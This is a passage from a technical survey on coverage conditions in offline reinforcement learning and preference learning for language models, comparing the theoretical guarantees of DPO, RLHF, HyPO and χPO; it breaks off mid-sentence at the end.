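The coverage coefficients so far compare how often a policy produces a whole response with how often that response appears in the data. In general reinforcement learning, a policy acts over $H$ steps, choosing an action $a_h$ in a state $s_h$ at each step. Theorists often require only that the data contain the states and actions the policy would reach, which need not appear in the same combination. In robotics, this weaker condition can exponentially reduce the amount of data needed. It makes no difference for language models, because the state already contains all the text so far.

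### Two coefficients

Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the same probability for the data. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions. The per-step and per-trajectory concentrability coefficients are

$$C_{\mathrm{st}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{tr}}(\pi)=\max_{\tau}\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

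The coverage coefficient for single steps never exceeds the one for whole trajectories. The probability of reaching a state and action is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through them, and a ratio of two sums is at most the largest ratio between their corresponding terms.

The per-trajectory coefficient can be far larger than the per-step coefficient. Suppose the state is just the step number, and the data are collected by taking action a or b with equal probability at each step. For the policy that always chooses a, the per-step coefficient is 2 and the per-trajectory coefficient is $2^H$, which is 1,048,576 for 20 steps. Zhan and colleagues state in general that $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ can equal $C^H$ when $C_{\mathrm{st}}=C$. The example in their proof is more extreme, because the data never contain one of the target policy's trajectories and $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is therefore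 infinite.

### Two lower bounds for comparisons of trajectories

Zhan and colleagues prove that good per-step coverage is not enough to learn from comparisons of trajectories, even if the reward is additive (a sum of per-step rewards). In a two-step example that shows why, one candidate reward function gives 1 each time the policy chooses a, and the other gives 1 each time it chooses b.

| Actions | Share of the data | Total if a earns 1 | Total if b earns 1 |
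|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, then a | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| a, then a | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b, then b | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both trajectories in the data have a total reward of 1 under either reward function, so every comparison is a coin flip and collecting more of them doesn't help. The best policy chooses a twice under one function and b twice under the other. Any policy's losses under the two functions add up to 2, so every learner loses at least 1 under one of them. But each action makes up half the data at each step, so the per-step coefficient is only 2. The published theorem covers every $C>1$ and gives an unavoidable loss of a constant times $\min\{C-1,1\}$.

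Their second lower bound shows that some problem with $C_{\mathrm{tr}}\le C$ forces a loss of at least a constant times $\min\{C-1,\sqrt{(C-1)/n}\}$. In the construction for $C \ge 2$, a fraction $1/C$ of the trajectories in the data repeat $a$ at every step, and the rest repeat $b$. The first kind has a total reward of either $1/2+x$ or $1/2-x$, and all other trajectories have a reward of exactly $1/2$. When $C$ is large, only about $2/C$ of the comparisons pair the two kinds, so by the same argument as in the lower bound for linear rewards, the learner cannot detect gaps much below $\sqrt{C/n}$. The pessimistic algorithm FREEHAND achieves this dependence on $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ and $n$, so no method can do much better than FREEHAND in the worst case.

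The per-step coefficient in this second construction is also $C$, since the action $a$ makes up a fraction $1/C$ of the actions at every step. Therefore, only the first bound shows that a learner needs trajectory coverage even when step coverage is good. Kang and Oh, whose adversarial method assumes trajectory coverage, cite the lower bound to highlight the importance of such coverage.

### Turning totals into step rewards

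Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their learner sees trajectories with only the total reward attached. It uses half the data to fit a reward function for single steps, choosing the one whose totals best match the recorded totals by least squares. It then fills in the missing step rewards in the other half and runs any offline algorithm designed for step rewards. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

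$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{st}}(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The basic version needs per-step coverage of every policy in the class, and a pessimistic version needs it only for the best one.

The obvious worry is that errors cancel. An estimate that is too high at one step and too low at another can match every total in the data and still misjudge a policy that combines the steps differently. In the coin-flip example this cannot happen. Let $e_h(a)$ be the error in the estimated reward for action a at step $h$. The data choose each action independently, so the mean squared error of the totals is $m^2+\sum_h v_h$, where $m$ is the average error in the total and $v_h$ is the variance of the error at step $h$. With a fair coin, $e_h(a)$ differs from the average error at that step by exactly $\sqrt{v_h}$. The error for the trajectory that always chooses a is therefore at most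 $|m|+\sum_h\sqrt{v_h}$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\Big(|m|+\sum_{h=1}^H\sqrt{v_h}\Big)^2\le (H+1)\Big(m^2+\sum_{h=1}^H v_h\Big).$$

With 20 steps, the squared error on that trajectory is at most 21 times the mean squared error on the data, whereas the bound based on the trajectory ratio would be a million times the mean squared error.

The general proof replaces independence with the weaker assumption that the data came from a Markov policy, one that chooses each action from the current state alone. Given the current state, earlier steps carry no information about later ones. If the errors before some frequently visited state varied a lot between trajectories, the errors after it could not consistently cancel them, and the totals would vary too. So for most states that the data reach, the summed errors before and after the state are each nearly constant across trajectories.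 The exceptional states are rare in the data and at most $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ times as common under the target policy as in the data.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the mean squared error grows by a factor of at most order $H^3C_{\mathrm{st}}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simplified the proof and improved the dependence on $H$. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) uses a form in which the square of the average error under the target is at most $H\,C_{\mathrm{st}}$ times the mean squared error on the data. In the example, that factor is 40, not far above the 21 from the direct calculation.

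The conversion also works for comparisons. Jia and colleagues replace least squares with maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model and obtain an error of order $H^{3/2}Ve^{2V}\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{st}}/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. If $V$ grows in proportion to the number of steps $H$, then $e^{2V}$ is exponential in $H$ and cancels the improvement.

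Ren and Xie prove a tighter bound for learning from total rewards. They jointly fit the step rewards and a pessimistic estimate of the policy's value. When each step's reward ranges from 0 to 1, so that totals reach $H$, the loss is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{st}}(\pi^*)/n}$, up to logarithms. On the same scale, the bound of Jia and colleagues is of order $H^{5/2}$. No method can improve on $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, even on a chain with one state per step, two actions and a coefficient of at most 2. Learning from totals to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, while the known lower bound with step rewards is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. For comparisons, the leading term is the same apart from constants that depend on the comparison model and the range of totals.

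Developers often get step scores another way, by completing a partial solution several times and averaging the outcomes. The average estimates a Q-value, the total reward expected from that step on. Jia and colleagues prove that training on Q-values as if they were step rewards can produce a bad policy. Suppose one route earns 1 at the first step and 0 at the second, while another earns 0 and then 0.6. Adding up the Q-values counts the later reward twice, so the second route scores 1.2 and the first scores 1, even though the first earns more. Using the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average value of the state, avoids the double counting, and the best policy stays the same whichever policy completes the solutions.

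### Why the results are compatible

The table sets out what each result assumes. All the coverage conditions in it are probability ratios.

| Result | Reward | Source of the data | Labels | Coverage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, first bound | additive | any distribution over trajectories | comparisons | per step, best policy | does not shrink with n |
| Zhan and colleagues, second bound | any function of the trajectory | any distribution over trajectories | comparisons | per trajectory, best policy | at least order √(C/n) |
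| Jia and colleagues | additive | one Markov policy | totals or comparisons | per step, all policies (best policy only, for totals with pessimism) | shrinks as √(C/n) |
| Ren and Xie, upper bounds | additive | one Markov policy | totals or comparisons | per step, best policy | shrinks as √(C/n) |

Additivity does not explain the difference between the first row and the last two, because the first lower bound also assumes it. The labels do not explain it either, because both trajectories in that counterexample have a total of 1, so exact totals would be as uninformative as comparisons. Nor does the way the compared trajectories are sampled explain it. Zhan and colleagues require only one of the two sampling distributions to cover the target, while the later papers draw both trajectories from the same policy, but the counterexample also uses the same distribution for both.

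The difference lies in how the actions in the data are chosen. In the counterexample, the second action is always the opposite of the first, which a Markov policy cannot ensure because the state does not record the first action. A Markov policy that chooses *a* with probability 1/2 at each step takes *a* twice in a quarter of its trajectories and *b* twice in another quarter. Comparing those two trajectories shows which reward function is correct.

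Such data could easily arise in practice. Pooling data from a policy that chooses a and then b with data from one that chooses b and then a gives exactly the data in the counterexample, and both policies are Markov. Guarantees based on per-step coverage therefore do not automatically extend to data sets that combine several sources.

The positive results still depend on the reward being a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie consider a reward of 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Even with a per-step coefficient of at most 2, the loss of any learner that sees $n$ labelled trajectories can be at least $\frac14(1-n\,2^{1-H})$, where $H$ is the number of steps. With 20 steps, bringing this bound below 1/8 requires more than 262,144 trajectories. If every step has two options and only one is right, random choices succeed at all 20 steps about once in a million attempts, and a failure gives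 almost no indication of which step went wrong.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem in which the learner collects its own data and the reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of $d$ features. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough if the learner observes the reward at each step, but the number is exponential in $d$ if it observes only the total. Learning from totals can therefore be much harder when the guarantee for step rewards relies on the form of the reward function rather than on probability ratios.

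### For a language model, the two coefficients are equal

Yuan and colleagues write text generation as a sequence of steps in which each action is a token, $a_h=y_h$, and the state is the prompt with all the tokens so far, $s_h=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{h-1})$. At the last step, the state and action together are the prompt and the entire response. If the prompts have the same distribution in both cases, then

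$$\frac{d_H^\pi(s_H,a_H)}{\mu_H(s_H,a_H)}=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}.$$

The per-step coefficient is therefore at least as large as the per-trajectory one, and it can never be larger, so the two are equal. If a policy gives each token of some response twice the probability that the data distribution does, the ratio is 2 after one token, 1,024 after ten and about a million after twenty. In a conversation with several turns, the state also includes the user's messages. Their probabilities depend only on the conversation so far, so they cancel from the ratio and leave a product over all the model's tokens.

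With states defined this way, the two conditions behind the positive results always hold. Any distribution over responses is Markov, even one pooled from several models, because the state includes everything that came before. Any reward is additive, because the whole reward can be assigned to the last token. The theorem of Jia and colleagues therefore applies to language models, but its coefficient becomes the whole-response coefficient, as they acknowledge when they discuss DPO. In the two-step counterexample, adding the first action to the state makes the data Markov but also makes the per-step coefficient infinite, because the data never contain action a at both steps.

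Per-step coverage reduces the data needed only when different histories lead to the same state, as when a robot arm reaches the same position by different movements. In text generation, different histories never lead to the same state, so treating the response as a single action, as most of the theory does, does not increase the coverage needed. Restricting the reward class can still reduce it, as it does for linear rewards.

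### Comparisons of single actions

Labellers can also compare steps directly. Zhan and colleagues analyse data in which each record contains a state, two actions and the labeller's choice between them. The probability of each choice depends on the difference in $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. For a language model, a labeller might compare two possible next sentences of an unfinished answer. The assumption is demanding because the labeller must judge each sentence by its best continuation rather than the one the model would write.

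Their algorithm estimates the optimal advantage of each action by maximum likelihood and then acts greedily. It is not pessimistic, because pessimism requires a worst-case value for every policy and these data do not provide one. $Q^*$ gives the value of an action when all later actions are optimal, not when the policy makes mistakes later. The data also do not record which state follows an action, so the learner cannot work out which states a policy will reach.

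*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) shows that the problem remains even when the learner observes rewards and transitions. In the paper's example, two first actions have average rewards of $1/2$ and $1/2+\Delta$. The better one leads, through a large set of intermediate states, to a final state where the data contain the best action. The other leads to a final state where the best action is one of two that the data never contain, so a learner that goes there has to guess. Both final states have the same optimal value, so the first actions differ in $Q^*$ only by $\Delta$. The learner needs at least on the order of $\min\{\sqrt{|\mathcal S|},\,1/\Delta^2\}/\varepsilon$ samples, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, even though it considers just four value functions, one of them correct, and the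 data cover the best policy well.

Near-ties are dangerous because a small error in the estimate can send the learner into states that the data do not cover, where it may lose far more than the gap between the two actions. Zhan and colleagues therefore assume a soft margin, which makes near-ties rare at the states that the best policy visits. For some $t_0, m>0$, and for every action $a$, step and gap $t>0$,

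$$\Pr_{s\sim\pi^*}\big(0<Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,a)<t\big)\le (t/t_0)^m.$$

The greedy policy differs from the best one at such a state only if the gap is below $t$ or the estimated advantage difference is wrong by at least $t$. The margin condition bounds the probability of the first event by $(t/t_0)^m$, and the probability of the second is at most the mean squared error divided by $t^2$. Choosing $t$ to balance the two bounds gives a loss that shrinks as $n^{-m/(m+2)}$, which is $n^{-1/3}$ for $m=1$ and $n^{-1/2}$ for $m=2$. The rate approaches $1/n$ if every gap exceeds some fixed size.

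The assumption as printed allows exact ties, but the argument fails when they occur. If two first actions are equally good and only one leads to states in the data, the learner cannot determine from the comparisons which one to take. The guarantee therefore holds only if the best action is unique at the states that the best policy visits.

With that correction, the data must cover only the states that the best policy visits and all the actions available in those states. Zhu and colleagues had needed coverage of the entire state space for data of this kind. Comparing actions also reduces the effect of a wide reward range, because the bound depends on the range of advantages, which can be much smaller than the range of total rewards. If total rewards differ by up to 10 but advantages by only 2, the factor $\kappa$ falls from about 22,000 to 9.5.

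The gain is smaller for language models because each state is a prefix, so the data must still cover the best policy's responses up to the last step. The bound is also proportional to the number of actions, which is the vocabulary size if each action is a token.

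## Why does DPO need broader coverage than RLHF with a reward model?

The coverage a method needs depends on its algorithm as well as on the data and the function class. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage while RLHF with a reward model needs only partial coverage, although both optimise the same KL-regularised objective and can learn from the same comparisons. The difference comes from how each method applies the penalty for leaving the reference policy. DPO applies it only to responses in the data, so probability can move to other responses without raising the loss. RLHF samples responses from the policy during training and applies the penalty to those samples.

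Song and colleagues call RLHF "online" and DPO "offline", but "online" here means only that the learner samples from its current policy. A reward model trained once on the existing comparisons scores the samples, and labellers make no new comparisons. In this theorem, RLHF does better because it stays close to the data. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) instead attributes RLHF's advantage to exploration, on the grounds that online methods can find good responses that the data never covered. But a fixed reward model adds no new information about such responses, and RLHF never produces a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

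Other papers use similar terms for methods that do collect new labels. For example, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* uses "on-policy" this way. That paper's lower bound for learning from a fixed set of comparisons applies both to DPO and to RLHF as Song and colleagues define it.

### Local KL-ball coverage

Song and colleagues assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, so $\mu=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Global coverage then means that $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is at most some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every policy. The weaker condition considers only policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy:

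$$C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}} = \max_{\pi:\ \mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})]\le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}\ \max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

These policies form a "KL ball" around the reference policy, and local KL-ball coverage means that $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ is reasonably small. $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ never exceeds $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$, because the ball contains only some of the policies. The condition helps only if the algorithm is guaranteed to return a policy inside the ball.

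### How DPO can leave the data

The counterexample has one prompt and three responses, and the reference policy covers only two of them. The table uses $\beta=1$.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Optimal policy | Possible DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.661 |
| $y_2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.243 |
| $y_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 |

A policy's implicit reward is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. With the constant set to 0.62, the optimal policy's implicit rewards equal the true ones. The DPO policy's implicit rewards are then 0.9 for $y_1$ and −0.1 for $y_2$, each too low by 0.1, so its mean squared error on the data is only 0.01. But lowering both rewards by 0.1 multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to $y_3$. Since the reference policy never produces $y_3$, the KL divergence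 is infinite and the regularised objective is minus infinity.

The DPO loss does not reflect the problem, because the two implicit rewards still differ by exactly 1. Lowering both by 4.6 would put 99% of the probability on $y_3$ and leave the loss unchanged. *C2-DPO* (2025) explains that, for each pair of responses, minimising the loss imposes only one constraint relating their two probabilities, so both can fall towards zero together. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) has a similar example, in which a policy ranks the two covered responses correctly but puts most of its probability on a third that people strongly disprefer.

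Song and colleagues' construction works for any positive reward error, however small. Earlier counterexamples allowed arbitrarily large reward errors and assumed that labellers never disagree. Song and colleagues also prove a similar failure for identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method with a squared loss. RLHF avoids this failure because putting any probability on $y_3$ would incur an infinite penalty.

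### The two guarantees

Let $J_\beta$ be the regularised objective under the true reward, and let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error in reward differences over pairs of responses from the reference policy. Both proofs start from the fact that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ maximises the regularised objective for its own reward $\hat r$, which for DPO is the implicit reward. Comparing $\hat\pi$ with $\pi^*$ on that objective makes the KL terms cancel and gives

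$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\,y'\sim\hat\pi}\big[\Delta_{\hat r}(x,y,y')\big],$$

where $\Delta_{\hat r}$ is again the error in a reward difference. An average error is at most the root-mean-square error. Under global coverage, a pair is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}^2$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ as in the data, so

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})\ \le\ C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

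The theorem assumes a small $\varepsilon$, which may be impossible to achieve with a misspecified policy class. The theorem is therefore compatible with Gopalan and colleagues' example of DPO failing under global coverage.

For RLHF, Song and colleagues add the assumption that the reward model's output always lies between $-R'$ and $R'$. The solution of the regularised problem satisfies

$$\log\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\hat r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)\ \le\ \frac{R'}{\beta}+\frac{R'}{\beta},$$

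because $Z(x)$ averages numbers no smaller than $e^{-R'/\beta}$. The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side, so it is at most $2R'/\beta$ too. If the true reward obeys the same limit, both $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ lie in the KL ball of that radius, and the argument used for DPO gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})\ \le\ C_{2R'/\beta}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

Under realizability, maximum likelihood makes $\varepsilon$ shrink as $1/n$, so both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ and differ only in the coverage constant. Neither bound's dependence on that constant is tight, since bounding the errors under $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ separately replaces each constant $C$ with $\sqrt{2C}$.

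### How much depends on the premises

The divergence can be infinite only if the reference policy gives some response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model's softmax never does. Suppose instead that the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million. The policy that moves 9.5% of its probability to $y_3$ still has a mean squared error of about 0.01 on the data, but its divergence is now 1.10, compared with 0.11 for the optimal policy. Its regularised value is now finite but still much lower than the optimal policy's, at −0.44 compared with 0.62.

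The divergence grows with the logarithm of how unlikely the response was. If $y_3$ were a 50-token text, with each token having a reference probability of one in 1,000, moving 9.5% of the probability to it would produce a divergence of about 33.

The second premise is that the reward model's output is bounded. Song and colleagues assume this only for RLHF and acknowledge that without it RLHF could fail on the same example. They justify the difference by noting that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, whereas a policy's implicit reward has no equally natural limit. In the one-in-a-million example, the bad DPO policy has an implicit reward of about 12 for $y_3$. RLHF could never produce that policy with a reward model limited to the range from −1 to 1.

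DPO would provably have the same guarantee as RLHF if it first discarded every policy whose divergence from the reference policy is above $2R'/\beta$. The separation between the two methods therefore comes from RLHF's limit on this divergence, which DPO lacks. Sampling matters because estimating a policy's divergence requires responses from that policy.

The KL ball excludes fewer policies than it seems to. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=1$ its radius is 2, so the bad DPO policy, whose divergence is 1.10, lies inside it. Some policies in the ball give $y_3$ a probability of about 18%, which makes $C_{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ about 179,000. The constant for global coverage is a million, so the weaker condition reduces it by a factor of less than six. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can be exponentially large, and their condition in effect assumes that it is not.

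A bounded reward implies more than their theorem uses. The inequality for the log-ratio holds for every response, so the RLHF policy gives each response at most $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times its reference probability. In the example that factor is 7.4, so the probability of $y_3$ stays below one in 100,000. This bound explains the advantage of RLHF better than the KL ball does, but only when $\beta$ is large relative to the range of rewards. With $R'=1$ and the $\beta=0.05$ used in Song and colleagues' experiments, the factor is about $2\times10^{17}$.

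### HyPO

Discarding policies by their divergence is impractical for a language model, so Song and colleagues turned the limit into a penalty. Their 2024 algorithm, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

HyPO computes the first term from the recorded comparisons and estimates the second from responses sampled from the current policy (two per prompt in the experiments). These responses don't need labels, and HyPO doesn't train a reward model.

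The experiments used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts to summarise, and two sizes of the open language model Pythia. GPT-4 judged 600 of the summaries. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
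| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The theory predicts the lower divergence, and the win rate also rose. The extra sampling raised training time from 1–2 hours to 4–5 hours. In results that Song and colleagues took from an earlier paper with a similar set-up, PPO still had a higher win rate. They therefore say their theory may not explain every benefit of online RLHF, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

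In a general chat experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also included a length penalty here, so the difference may not come from the KL term alone.

### Can DPO training reach such a policy?

The counterexample shows that the DPO loss allows a bad policy, but Gopalan and colleagues object that DPO might never return it. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) support this objection in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*. They analyse gradient descent, assuming that training can change the score (logit) of each response almost independently, and find that each response's probability changes in proportion to its current value. A response that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero, so training from the reference policy cannot reach the policy in the original counterexample.

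Under the same assumption, training cannot produce the one-in-a-million version either. Training on a comparison of $y_1$ and $y_2$ raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount. After training, one logit is 0.5 above its starting value, the other is 0.5 below, and the probability of $y_3$ has fallen slightly.

Probability can still move to a third response if the rejected response was much likelier than the preferred one. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response 5%, the rejected one 90% and a third one 5%, and the true reward gap is 1. Training lowers the weight of the rejected response by far more than it raises the weight of the preferred one. The third response rises to 7.4%, although no comparison includes it. According to a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), this kind of shift is strongest for outputs that were already likely before training.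 In the paper's measurements of a model during DPO training, the probability of such an output rose.

Real networks share weights between responses, so logits do not move independently. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected responses during DPO training and found that it fell steadily, so probability moved to responses outside the data. The paper attributes this to both the form of the loss and the fixed data set. But two responses usually hold a tiny share of a language model's probability even before training, so almost all the probability was already outside the data. The fall also does not show whether the other responses are worse, and under a linear reward they can be better.

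Ma and colleagues propose a different cause. Whenever the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one, DPO's gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability is larger than its gradient with respect to the preferred one's. Coverage still mattered in their simulations, where DPO's updates resembled PPO's when the data came from the current policy but deviated further when it came from a very different distribution.

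### When the function classes differ

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal solutions if their reward and policy classes can express the same rewards and the policy class contains the best DPO policy. This holds for any coverage and any number of comparisons. It does not contradict the separation shown by Song and colleagues, because they restrict RLHF to bounded rewards but allow DPO's implicit rewards to be unbounded.

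Shi and colleagues study the case where the classes cannot express the true reward or the optimal policy. They assume unlimited comparisons of responses from the reference policy and exact optimisation. Every response with a positive reference probability then appears often enough, so the methods no longer differ because of coverage.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
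|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

When the reward class is sufficient but the policy class is restricted, RLHF finds the best policy in that class, while DPO may not, as in the example of Gopalan and colleagues. Collecting fresh comparisons during training does not always help DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its objective close to RLHF's.

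DPO has the advantage if the reward class is the restricted one. When the reward model can only give two responses equal scores, RLHF leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A sufficiently flexible DPO policy can still learn from the comparisons which response people prefer.

Either case could arise in practice. A simple reward can require a complicated policy, which favours RLHF. But OpenAI trained InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters.

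Even if both classes are sufficient, the methods can perform differently when data is limited. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either with DPO or as an ordinary reward model. The reward model learned the preferences better when comparisons were scarce. This fits their theorem about sparse rewards, although *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) objects that the theorem needs an unusual form of reward model and an estimation method tailored to the true reward. That paper also distinguishes how well DPO's implicit reward ranks responses from how good a policy DPO produces.

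### Does coverage explain the gap in experiments?

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations by training Pythia models on TL;DR, using DPO throughout. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt from its starting policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and trained on the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o judged the online version's summaries better. A round of online training with no further human labels also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

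Both versions used the same regulariser, so Swamy and colleagues conclude that weak regularisation cannot explain the whole gap. But the experiment does not hold coverage fixed, because the online pairs came from the policy the learner had to stay close to, while the human comparisons involved summaries from various policies.

Another experiment used offline pairs that were all drawn from the starting policy and labeled by GPT-4o. Online DPO from that policy then did only about as well as offline DPO, which we would expect if coverage caused part of the gap. Online training still improved the policy produced by offline DPO.

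Their measurements of reward accuracy are stronger evidence that something besides coverage is involved. On held-out comparisons from the same distribution as the training data, an ordinary reward model was the most accurate, followed by a reward built from a policy's token probabilities and then DPO's implicit reward. All three started from the same model and used the same data. Poor coverage cannot explain these differences, because the training data cover the responses being compared.

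Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, training may need fewer comparisons to find a simple reward function. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In support, they report that reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good as larger ones at picking the best of several samples. The proposal also fits the main results, but they have no way to test it by restricting DPO directly to such policies.

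The gap also varies with model size. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After online reinforcement learning, a model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 32.5% of the problems, slightly fewer than with the best offline methods, at 46 times the cost. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 58.0% after online reinforcement learning, against 54.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 49.8% after DPO. The paper attributes the reversal to the larger model's ability to generate enough correct solutions to learn from. Correct solutions provide information that a reward model fitted to old comparisons does not, so these results do not test the separation that Song and colleagues proved.

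## Is covering one good policy enough for language-model fine-tuning?

Covering one good policy is enough in theory. The FREEHAND algorithm of Zhan and colleagues competes with any policy that the data cover, but nobody can run its worst-case search over reward functions on a language model. Practical methods instead rely on a KL penalty for caution, and one of them, DPO, can fail when the data cover only some policies. Huang and colleagues prove that a practical method can also compete with any covered policy if it uses a stronger penalty than the KL divergence. Other papers prove that methods with an ordinary KL penalty learn even faster, which is compatible with this result because they judge a policy by its reward minus the penalty, not by its reward alone.

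### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Suppose the compared responses come from the reference policy, so $\mu=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The average probability ratio of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\bar C^\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Tang and colleagues show that if a reward model has root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy, its average error under $\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}\,\varepsilon$. A penalty that protects against reward errors should therefore grow with $\bar C^\pi$, but the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio between $\pi$ and the reference policy.

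Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion samples, and otherwise follows the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only 0.15, but its average ratio is about 100,000. A reward model can overestimate this response by 1 while adding only a billionth to its mean squared error. At $\beta=0.05$, the move adds a KL penalty of 0.0076. If this response has an estimated reward of 1 and all others have 0, the move raises the average estimated reward by 0.01, which is more than the penalty, so the optimiser will make it.

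The optimiser will in fact go much further, because a bounded reward limits its probability ratios only loosely. Log-ratios differ by at most $R/\beta$ and some response has a ratio of at most 1, so

$$\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le e^{R/\beta}.$$

So the reference policy always covers the regularised optimum to some extent, but the coverage can be exponentially poor. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is about $5\times10^8$. The one-in-a-billion response comes close to this limit, because the optimal policy for the estimated reward produces it a third of the time. If the estimate is wrong, a third of the policy's answers are bad, and labellers would need about 500 million comparisons, on average, to see the response once.

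### χPO

The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence measures the average ratio directly:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right] = \frac{\bar C^\pi-1}{2}.$$

This divergence is about 50,000 for the policy that moves 1% of its probability. At $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is 2,500, far more than any possible gain in reward.

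Huang and colleagues wanted to train the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does, which requires writing the reward in terms of the optimal policy. The $\chi^2$ penalty alone does not allow this, because its optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and such a policy no longer determines their rewards. They therefore add the KL divergence, which keeps every probability positive, and maximise

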